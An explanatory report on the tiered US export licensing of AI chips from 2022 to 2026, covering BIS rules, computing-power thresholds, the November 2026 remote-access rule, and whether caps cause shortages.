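# Tiered licensing of AI chips and computing power: shortages, diversion and evasion

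## How AI chips are made, sold and licensed for export

An AI chip is a processor that trains or runs artificial-intelligence models and is fast enough to fall under US export rules. Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before they send such chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to other countries, companies and kinds of chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It sorts buyers and products into tiers. Data centres in some countries can order chips without a licence, those in other countries need a licence that officials will probably grant, and Chinese companies need one that officials will probably refuse. BIS has also written caps on the computing power that a country, company or data centre may receive, but it never enforced the country caps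 it published in January 2025.

Governments have rationed other goods by category, such as oil and refrigerants, and have often faced shortages, smuggling and legal workarounds. Whether licensing AI chips leads to the same problems depends partly on who handles the chips between factory and user, and on which of those transfers the law covers.

### What the chip does and why buyers want thousands

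An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters, and running the model applies them to new input. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip does many of the individual multiplications at once. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read from it at 3.35 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia.

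A large model does not fit on one H100. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 350 gigabytes, so just storing them takes five H100s, not counting working memory. Splitting the work over many chips also makes training faster, as long as the chips can exchange results quickly. Nvidia therefore sells the H100 in servers of four or eight, where a dedicated link carries data between chips at 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 over the standard connection. Network cables join the servers into clusters. Each chip can draw up to 700 watts, so clusters are housed in data centres with heavy power and cooling.

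The buyers most relevant to the export rules want hundreds or thousands of chips in one place, because a few individual H100s are of little use to a company training a large model.

### From design to rented hour

Nvidia designs the H100 but does not manufacture it. It sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. TSMC in Taiwan is the foundry for most AI chips. Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. A packager joins the processor and memory into one unit and tests it. TSMC does much of this packaging, but some designers hire a separate firm. Server makers mount the chips in servers, which they sell to data-centre operators directly or through distributors. The operators use the computing power themselves or rent it out over a network, which is known as remote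 access.

Each of these companies knows its own customer, but what else it knows varies. Even the foundry, which physically makes the chip, may not know whether the product falls under the export rules, as BIS (2025) explains in a rule on foundries and packagers. The export rules depend on the speed of the finished product, which the foundry cannot easily measure. Its contract may bar it from studying the design file, and the file may not be enough to determine the speed anyway. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever the customer claimed about its speed. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limit. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion, then hire an outside packager to build it into something faster than the rules allow. BIS responded by relying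 on facts that a foundry can check. The foundry already knows the manufacturing process, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packager.

For an H100 this gap hardly matters, since TSMC knows what Nvidia is ordering. The final customer for Nvidia's chips is harder to trace. A memory maker deals with the designer or packager and may never learn who ends up with the product. Nvidia knows which server makers it supplies, and it may know the largest final customers because they negotiate with it. A server maker that sells to a distributor has to rely on the distributor to say who the final customer is. The distributor knows who took delivery, but that buyer may be a front. BIS reports persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

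The data-centre operator knows who pays for rented computing time, but may not know whether that customer is working for somebody else. The companies that sold the hardware know nothing about the renters unless the operator tells them. BIS moved to close this gap in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rule, explains that sellers must now obtain enough information about a foreign data centre's customer checks to tell whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls its customers. The restricted countries are those under a US arms embargo (BIS Country Group D:5) and Macau. If the operator cannot or will not supply the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use.

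### Measuring computing power

The export rules measure a chip's speed with a single number called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on.

For the H100, Nvidia lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero, and Nvidia notes that the speed is half as high without it. The calculation for TPP uses the lower speed:

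1,979 ÷ 2 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from looking faster just because it works on shorter numbers. At 8 bits the H100 does twice as many operations, 3,958 trillion with sparsity, and 3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 gives the same 15,800. The 15,800 figure is for the top version of the chip. Nvidia also sells an H100 plug-in card with a listed 16-bit speed of 1,513 trillion, for which the same calculation gives about 12,100.

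Licence applicants add up the TPP of every chip in the shipment, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints them. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 126,700. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is about 750 H100s, which is roughly 95 eight-chip servers.

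The number of H100-equivalents in a mixed stock of chips is the stock's total computing power divided by that of one H100. Analysts can use this measure to add old chips to new ones and to compare a smuggled shipment with a national total. The totals are rough because TPP counts arithmetic and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Nvidia's H100 NVL, for example, has 94 gigabytes of memory, more than the standard H100, and faster access to it. Its TPP is only about 13,400, or 0.85 of an H100, but it could well be the better chip for running a large model, where memory is often the bottleneck.

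### How US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States, but they still fall under the US Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, the regulations cover some foreign-made goods as well as anything produced in the United States, no matter how many times it is resold.

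Under one test described in BIS's *What is a reexport?*, a foreign product generally comes under the regulations if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to a country that the US has designated as supporting terrorism. A server assembled in Malaysia could come under them this way.

The other test, the foreign direct product rule, is based on how a company made the item. A product can fall under US law if it results directly from certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that does. This covers nearly all AI chips because, according to BIS, making advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools. The test originally depended on where the product was going, but for advanced chips it now applies to every destination. The rule of November 2026 kept this scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim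 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That rule also removed the allowance for small amounts of US content where a seller knows that a foreign-made product containing covered chips will serve restricted companies above the 12 million limit.

Once a chip is under the regulations, three kinds of movement can require a licence. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment out of the United States. Goods that only pass through a country count as exported to their final destination, so a server sent to Shanghai through Singapore needs the same licence as one sent directly. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers shipments from one foreign country to another, and a chip sent from Taiwan to Malaysia can count as a reexport even if it has never been in the United States. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. A Malaysian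 distributor makes such a transfer if it hands servers to a different Malaysian company from the one on the order, and customs officers have no reason to check because the servers do not cross a border.

Renting a chip does not fit neatly into any of these definitions, because the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results of its computations. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS once advised that providing computing capacity was a service not covered by the regulations.

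### What a licence is and how officials decide

A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. Whether a seller needs one depends on the product's classification and destination, and on who will use it and for what. Some transactions qualify for a licence exception, which lets the seller proceed without applying if it meets certain conditions. When a seller does have to apply, the outcome depends heavily on the policy officials use to review the application.

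BIS (2023) set three policies for reviewing AI chip licence applications in its October 2023 rule. Applications for restricted countries faced a presumption of denial, which means that officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Applications for other destinations that needed a licence got a presumption of approval. Companies did not qualify for this presumption if they or their ultimate parent had headquarters in a restricted country, so a Beijing firm could not obtain it by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. For certain products, BIS adopted case-by-case review, in which officials weigh the facts of each sale without a default.

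A seller that faces a presumption of denial will often not apply, so the number of refusals understates the number of sales the policy prevents. Under case-by-case review, the seller may apply and then wait without knowing whether to reserve the chips. Even a buyer that needs no licence can be refused chips if the seller is unsure of the rules. One commenter on the original rules warned BIS that firms unsure of their obligations would "over-comply" and hold back lawful exports. BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, but it did simplify them.

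### Shortage, diversion, evasion and avoidance

These four words describe different things, and arguments about chip controls often run them together.

A shortage exists when buyers want more at the going price than sellers deliver. For example, a university might offer the list price for a hundred servers and be put on a year-long waiting list. Export rules may play no part in this, since foundries and memory makers have limited capacity.

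Diversion means moving a chip, after a sale that looked lawful, to a place or user without the required licence. A distributor does this when it buys servers for a data centre in Malaysia and then sends them to Shenzhen.

Evasion means breaking the rules and hiding it. For example, a chip designer might give its foundry a false speed so that a controlled chip passes as an uncontrolled one. Much diversion is also evasion, because someone has to lie on the paperwork. Diversion can also happen without evasion, such as when a data centre sells old servers without realising that the new owner needs a licence.

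Avoidance means achieving a forbidden result in a way that the rules, as written or enforced, do not forbid. The standard example is Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips and instead rented time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this practice as apparently lawful until the rule of November 2026.

BIS says that some arrangements the industry considered legal avoidance of the export rules were violations. According to Holland & Knight, the agency's position is that a ban on supplying chips "for an entity" from a restricted country always covered these arrangements, including those where such a company was the main remote user of a data centre. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and the claims do not fit easily with the agency's old advice on computing services. Whether an arrangement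 counts as legal avoidance or illegal evasion can therefore depend on whose interpretation wins, and the answer can change after the fact.

The rental trade also shows how hard it is to tell whether sorting buyers into categories causes shortage, diversion, evasion and avoidance or only shows where they occur. As BIS tightened the controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies, according to National Law Review. The rules may have created that demand by pushing Chinese customers across a border, but companies were also building data centres all over the world in those years. A rule that treats neighbouring countries differently also draws investigators to the border between them, where they will find whatever was already going on.

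## What the tiered rules say, from October 2022 to November 2026

A chip export rule can sort sales by destination country, the location of the buyer's headquarters, chip performance, total computing power, and end use. US rules since 2022 have used all five, in combinations that changed almost every year.

Sellers can check some of these more easily than others. The destination is on the shipping papers and the performance is on the data sheet. Finding a buyer's headquarters takes more work because the seller has to trace its owners up to the ultimate parent. A quantity limit works only if somebody adds up the buyer's orders from every seller. End use is harder still because it can change after delivery, when a data centre takes on a new customer.

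### October 2022 and October 2023

BIS released its first AI chip rule on 7 October 2022, restricting chips mainly by destination and performance. Anyone sending an advanced AI chip to China needed a licence, and officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. An H100, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a 900-gigabyte link, exceeded both limits. BIS also restricted goods for supercomputers and advanced chip factories in China, so the controls depended partly on end use from the start.

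The rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia avoided it by slowing the link on chips for its Chinese customers while leaving the arithmetic alone. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls then applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a legal summary, BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match the power of a few restricted ones. Some chips just under the limits fell into what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a grey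 zone, where the seller had to notify BIS before shipping and BIS could then demand a licence.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement from China to about 40 countries. *Higher Fences* counts 43, and other lawyers' counts differ by a few. BIS used country groups that it already kept for other goods: D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), leaving out any country that was also in the favoured groups A:5 and A:6. The United Arab Emirates needed licences for AI chips because it was in D:4. Saudi Arabia and Vietnam needed them too. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were in none of the three groups, so their companies could order any number of H100s without a licence.

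The country lists that the chip rules borrow also change for reasons unrelated to chips. The State Department took Cambodia off its arms embargo list in November 2025, and BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* then removed the country from the D:5 group. This moved Cambodia out of the tier where officials refuse AI chips by default.

The larger change in 2023 was the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country now needed a licence for advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, even in London, where other buyers needed none. The rule therefore had three tiers. Applications for restricted countries and their companies were likely to be refused, applications for other buyers in the remaining licensed countries were likely to be approved, and everyone else needed no licence.

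### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have reversed this arrangement by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips everywhere and then exempting favoured buyers. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule also added a control on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced AI models whose developers had not published them.

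Under the rule, companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries, such as Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could have received any number of chips in those countries without a licence. Licence applications for restricted countries would still have been refused. Every other country, including Poland, India, Israel and Malaysia, went into a middle group, and BIS set a cap for each country in it.

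The cap was about 790 million TPP per country for the three years from 2025 to 2027. That equals roughly 49,900 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each, enough for one very large data centre or a few dozen modest ones. Officials would have presumed approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap, and refused any further applications.

Small orders fell outside the cap. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which works out to 1,699 Nvidia H100s. According to National Law Review, the White House described this amount as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). A university or hospital would rarely need more.

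Large operators could avoid the cap by obtaining BIS approval, for which they had to meet security and reporting conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade law firm's summary, gives 15 May 2025 as the date by which exporters had to comply with most of the rule, with the rest following in January 2026. There were two kinds of approval:

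- Universal approval was for companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country, which could then build in most of the world. According to the regulation as CustomsMobile reprints it, such a company could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the allied countries. It could place no more than 7% in any single country there, and an American company also had to keep at least half at home. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, that meant at most 250,000 outside the allied group, at most 70,000 in any one of those countries, and at least 500,000 in the United States.
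- National approval was for companies with headquarters anywhere outside the restricted countries, and covered one country at a time. The limit rose in steps to about 5.06 billion TPP per company in that country by the end of 2027, or some 320,000 H100s.

The percentages applied to everything that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so a company could not lower its share abroad by moving chips to an affiliate. It also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

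Chips for approved operators did not count towards the country cap. On paper, a single American cloud company with a million chips could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, while all Malaysian buyers without approval shared 50,000. The rule therefore left much more room for growth if a US company owned the hardware.

No one had to comply with these limits, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster attributes the change partly to protests from industry and allied governments. Claims about how the caps would have affected prices, supply or smuggling are therefore predictions.

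### What remained in force after May 2025

BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without removing it from the regulations. As late as August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still contained the conditions for approved operators. For eighteen months the written law required a licence for nearly the whole world, but BIS enforced it only for the 2023 country groups and for companies from restricted countries.

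This caused confusion over the headquarters test. For the fastest chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test out of its original paragraph and into the new worldwide requirement. Since BIS was not enforcing that requirement, exporters asked whether they could now sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. BIS answered more than a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said that the test dated from November 2023 and had never lapsed, and that sellers still needed a licence. It added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations could keep using chips they already had until further notice.

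An exporter could have worked this out from the history of the rules, but the question was fair, because the only paragraph that still contained the test for those chips was one BIS had said it was not enforcing.

### January 2026: H200-class chips for China

Until 2026 each change had either tightened the rules for China or left them unchanged. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip with the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. BIS published *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) on 13 January, and the rule took effect two days later.

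Exporters still needed a licence, but officials would review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this treatment to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The AMD MI325X, which BIS named alongside the H200, falls just under the first limit with a TPP of 20,919. The H100 is well within both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it stays under the presumption of denial.

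An applicant must meet several conditions. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. According to the summary in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chip, and that making more for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. The Chinese recipient must have adequate security. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States to confirm their performance. Pillsbury, another law firm, says that no company from a restricted country may control the laboratory, and that the laboratory can test a sample of each batch. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must supply a list of remote users.

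The certificate on foundry capacity is the hardest to check. Nvidia knows how much capacity it has reserved at TSMC, but it cannot easily prove what the foundry would have made for American customers without the Chinese order. The laboratory test is much firmer evidence, although it confirms only what the chip is, not where it will end up.

The rule also limits quantity. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. Unlike the country caps of 2025, this limit depends on the seller's American business, so a chip that sells badly in the United States can hardly go to China at all. If Nvidia had sold 400,000 H200s for American use, it could send China up to 200,000. That would be four times the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year allowance for a middle-group country such as India, and the same rule would have allowed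 China none.

At the same time, the government put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, using much the same performance thresholds, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes. The tariff can also apply to chips bound for China, because the test must take place in the United States and chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country for it. On a chip with a customs value of $30,000, the tariff would be $7,500.

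BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a Beijing company had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Beijing than for the same chips in its own data centre in Kuala Lumpur. The policy may since have changed, because A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says case-by-case review for these chips now also covers companies headquartered in China or Macau.

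### July 2026: the position of the United Arab Emirates

Law firms' summaries of the November 2026 rule seem to disagree about the Emirates. Holland & Knight list it among the countries facing a new licence requirement, while other summaries name only five new countries and leave it out. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes the country's treatment as favourable and unchanged. The apparent conflict stems from a separate rule that took effect on 10 July 2026.

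In that rule, which appeared as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS took the Emirates off the missile-technology list and put it in the favoured group A:5. Under the 2023 system that would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips altogether, because the requirement did not apply to A:5 countries. BIS did not want to go that far, so it kept the requirement for the Emirates by name and then exempted particular buyers:

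- Government agencies, including the armed forces, need no licence. State-owned companies and government contractors do not share this exemption.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries need none either. They are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.
- Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, are exempt until 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep their status.

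Other buyers in the Emirates need a licence, and officials review their applications with a presumption of approval. A company can also ask to join the exempt list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS has promised a favourable review of applications involving the Emirati investment company MGX.

AI chip sales to the Emirates have therefore needed licences continuously since November 2023. The November 2026 rule confirmed the July arrangement in the permanent text. A sale is exempt only if the recipient and every end user are on the approved list, and exempt sales are still subject to controls on end use, including the new one on data centres.

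The deadline for G42 and Core42 takes the headquarters test further than any earlier rule. BIS had previously taken a company's nationality as given when deciding what the company could buy. Here it offered two foreign companies continued access if they became American.

### November 2026: "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors"

BIS released the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026. The new rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published as Federal Register document 2026-23529, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Official US texts have used "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence since autumn 2026, so "SI models" in this rule means AI models.

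The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers, caps, small-order exception, approved-operator schemes and control on model weights. It keeps an exception for companies that make and assemble AI chips. The licence requirement again covers the 2023 country groups, plus the Emirates, and BIS adds two controls.

#### Five more countries

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced AI chips. BIS cites the risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Legal 500 puts the new total at about 45 countries. Officials review these applications case by case. They consider how well the country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS (National Law Review, 2026). These terms are stricter than those for Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, where officials still presume approval.

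In the five countries, recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no licence, as long as the exporter reports the sales each month. The reports must name the parties and their parents, the destination and any further end users, and give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore build in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there must apply for one to get the same servers. The reports will give BIS its first monthly record of where a large share of the chips in those countries went, though the record will cover only what exporters know and report.

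#### Computing power for restricted companies

The second control, the limit of 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s), applies in every foreign country. A seller needs a licence if it knows, or has good reason to know, that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than this much computing power to companies from restricted countries. According to National Law Review, earlier BIS guidance, from May 2025, told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. If an H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts is enough for some 7,000 chips, and the new limit is reached at about 1 megawatt.

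The 12 million TPP measures what restricted companies get, and the size of the data centre does not matter. An operator with 100,000 H100s can rent 700 to Chinese customers and stay below the limit, while an operator with 1,000 H100s exceeds it by renting them all. Several details make it harder to stay below:

- Linked data centres count as one. Sites are linked if they share workloads and work as a single pool, even if the only connection is digital. If two linked sites each rent 500 H100s to Chinese firms, they provide 15.8 million TPP together and need a licence.
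- Indirect access counts. A Singaporean company with no Chinese owner can bring a data centre over the limit if it rents chips there to train a model for a Chinese client.
- Later changes count. If a data centre starts renting to Chinese firms a year after delivery, whoever runs it must get BIS's authorisation then, even if it was not involved in the original sale.

The control exempts computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts to show each user. A party to the sale must file a report with BIS to use the exemption. A&O Shearman notes that it excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so an online shop could use exempt chips to rank its goods but not to run its chatbot.

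No licence exceptions apply to this control, and officials decide applications case by case. Legal 500 interprets the case-by-case review as a sign that BIS is open to granting licences, but notes that BIS has not explained what it will consider. The review policy is weak evidence either way until the first decisions come out.

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they would have trouble buying more chips. Morrison Foerster takes "significant" to mean above 12 million TPP, while A&O Shearman says the rule doesn't define the word for existing centres and the same figure is a reasonable guess. Operators must have the licence by the deadline, and one that applies in time may still be waiting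 when it passes. Legal 500 lists this among the questions BIS has left open. Shipments already on their way on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

#### Companies that design chips

BIS also tightened the rules for foundries and packagers. They must treat certain advanced chips as controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and they can no longer use some kinds of proof if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the licensed countries or the five new ones. They also need a licence to hand over a chip in the fastest category, wherever it is going, if BIS has neither approved nor authorised its designer. Holland & Knight point out that designers with headquarters in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption. The headquarters test therefore applies to chip designers as well as buyers.

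### One Malaysian order under each rule

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent half of them to a Chinese firm. The order totals 31.7 million TPP, and the Chinese firm's half is 15.8 million.

In October 2022 the order needed no licence because the chips were not going to China. The October 2023 rule did not clearly change this, since Malaysia was in none of the listed groups and the buyer was Malaysian. On BIS's disputed later reading, the rule did cover such an order if a restricted company bought the chips indirectly or used more than 50% of the computing power remotely. A Chinese firm that rented exactly half would not cross that threshold. If it had rented 1,001 chips, BIS would regard the sale as a violation, and it might also do so if the firm had paid for the servers in advance.

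Under the AI Diffusion Rule the operator would have needed a licence, because the order's 31.7 million TPP exceeded the small-order limit of 26.9 million. It could have received 1,699 chips that year without applying. The full order would have used 4% of Malaysia's cap, and officials would have presumed approval as long as the cap had room. According to National Law Review, the rule's controls on AI models would also have limited what the operator could do for its Chinese customer. After BIS's announcement of May 2025, the order again needed no licence.

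The January 2026 rule did not affect the sale to Malaysia, but it let the Chinese firm ask a supplier to apply to sell it H100s or H200s for use in China, subject to American laboratory tests, customer checks and a volume limit. An application to install the firm's own chips in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. Renting from the Malaysian operator was the easiest of the three options because it required no application.

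The order needs a licence under the November 2026 rule for two reasons. Malaysia is one of the five new countries and the buyer is not American, so all 2,000 chips need a licence. The Chinese firm's 15.8 million TPP also exceeds the 12 million limit. Officials would decide both questions case by case.

The operator could avoid the second requirement by renting the firm no more than 757 chips, as long as it had no other customers from restricted countries and no linked sites that served them. It would still need the country licence. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia would be exempt from the country licence but subject to the limit. A German-owned centre in Germany would also face only the limit. A locally owned centre in the Emirates would be subject to the limit too. It would also need a country licence, which officials presume they will approve, unless the recipient and all end users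 were on the approved list.

| | October 2022 | October 2023 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | China | About 40 countries | Worldwide, with 18 allies open and a middle group capped | China and Macau | About 45 countries, including the UAE on favourable terms |
| Buyer's headquarters | Does not decide who needs a licence | Companies from restricted countries need a licence anywhere | As in 2023, with easier access for US and allied companies | Chinese companies abroad keep the presumption of denial | As in 2023; US companies exempt in the five new countries |
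| Chip performance | TPP of 4,800 and a 600 GB/s link | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | As in 2023 | Case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s of memory speed | As in 2023, with the January 2026 review policy for slower chips |
| Quantity | No limit | No limit | About 49,900 H100s per country over three years; 1,699 per customer a year without a licence | Up to 50% of US shipments of the same product | 12 million TPP (just under 758 H100s) provided to restricted companies |
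| End use | Supercomputers and chip factories in China | The same, in more countries | Security conditions for approved operators | Checks on remote users | Computing power for restricted companies, in any foreign data centre |
| Malaysian order of 2,000 H100s, half for a Chinese renter | No licence | No licence | Licence | No licence | Licence, on two grounds |

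## Do tiers and caps cause shortages?

If a Malaysian data-centre company cannot get the AI chips it ordered, the cause may be a global shortage, in which foundries and memory makers produce less than the world wants. It may be rationing, in which the chips exist but a rule forbids selling more of them to that group of buyers. Or it may be delay, in which the sale is allowed in principle and the servers are ready, but BIS has not decided on the licence. A global shortage ends when producers expand, while BIS could end rationing by changing a rule and delay by deciding faster.

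### When a cap leaves a group short

The claim that caps cause shortages is usually about rationing. It assumes that the capped group wants more chips at the going price than the cap allows, that it cannot get chips or computing power elsewhere, and that sellers do not raise output. If all three hold, the group goes short.

A cap binds only if buyers want more chips than it allows. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country about 49,900 H100s over three years. These would draw about 70 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including the server and cooling. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* said data-centre operators in Malaysia had signed agreements for 8,400 megawatts of electricity by June 2026. About 30% of that is linked to American companies, which could have applied for approval to build outside the cap. Much of the rest is for ordinary web services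 or will never be used. Even so, other buyers' AI chips would have filled the cap by using about 1% of the total. The cap would probably have bound in Malaysia, but BIS never enforced it, so nobody can check.

The second premise is weaker because buyers have other ways to get computing power. A Malaysian company that cannot buy servers can rent time on an American cloud company's chips in the same country, and Chinese buyers can order slower processors from Huawei. Capped buyers may also turn to smugglers. A cap on chip purchases therefore reduces a group's computing power by less than the blocked chips would have provided.

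Chip output matters less to the capped group than the argument suggests. Extra production cannot reach the group if the cap is a fixed number, but it can if the cap is a percentage. Under the January 2026 limit on sales to China, for example, every two additional H200s shipped to American customers allow one more to go to China. Output matters much more for whether the cap adds to the world's unmet demand or only changes whose demand goes unmet.

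### Moving a shortage and creating one

Suppose the world produces 100 units of computing power a year. Open countries want 90, a middle group wants 30 and restricted countries want 20. Total demand is 140 units, so 40 go unmet even without licensing rules. If sellers divide the supply in proportion to orders, each buyer gets about 71% of what it asked for.

Suppose a rule bars sales to the restricted countries and caps the middle group at 10 chips. Sellers can still sell all 100 chips, because the open countries buy the other 90.

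| | Wants | Receives with no rule | Unmet with no rule | Receives under the rule | Unmet under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open countries | 90 | 64.3 | 25.7 | 90 | 0 |
| Middle group | 30 | 21.4 | 8.6 | 10 | 20 |
| Restricted countries | 20 | 14.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 20 |
| World | 140 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |

Total unmet demand is still 40. The rule has moved about 26 units from the other two groups to the open countries, whose buyers no longer have to wait. The cap left companies in the middle group short, but it did not make chips scarcer overall.

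This only works while permitted buyers are willing to buy everything the factories make. If the cap on the middle group were 5, permitted demand would be 95, sellers would be left with 5 unsold units, and unmet demand would rise to 45. Something similar happened with the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China under the earlier rules. Chips designed for one tier are hard to sell to another, so when the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia could not easily sell its stock elsewhere and took a charge of about $4.5 billion.

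The result also changes if output can grow. Suppose producers could expand from 100 to 140 units within a few years. Without the rule, they would do so and meet all demand. Under the rule, permitted demand is only 100, so they have no reason to expand, and the 40 units of unmet demand become permanent entirely because of the rule.

Producers would still expand if demand in the open countries kept growing. If open countries wanted 130 units instead of 90, producers could sell all 140 units they could build, even under the rule. The short-run effect of tiers therefore depends on whether factories are at full capacity, and the long-run effect depends on whether producers expect enough permitted customers to justify new factories.

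### What limited output in 2025 and 2026

Factories were at or near full capacity in both years. Advanced packaging was the tightest constraint in 2025, and TSMC said it was trying to double its advanced packaging capacity that year. Memory was also tight, and in October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire 2026 output. The country tiers did not cause these limits, and the companies could not have removed them quickly because new production lines take a long time to build.

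American buyers, who need no licence, had to wait too. Managers at Nvidia told Morgan Stanley analysts in October 2024 that the company's newest chips were sold out for the next twelve months. In November 2025 Nvidia said the chips it sells to cloud companies were sold out. A Malaysian company that ordered at either time would have joined the same queue, so a long wait in a country subject to licensing is not by itself evidence that licensing caused it.

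Electricity limits how many chips buyers can use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company risked having chips in stock that it could not plug in. Singapore's government rations data-centre power, and in August 2026 it provisionally allocated 50 megawatts to each of four operators, enough for roughly 36,000 H100s each. One of them, Digital Realty, told The Business Times after the November rule came out that so many customers wanted space in its new building that it had to choose between them. It would have had to turn customers away even if chips were plentiful.

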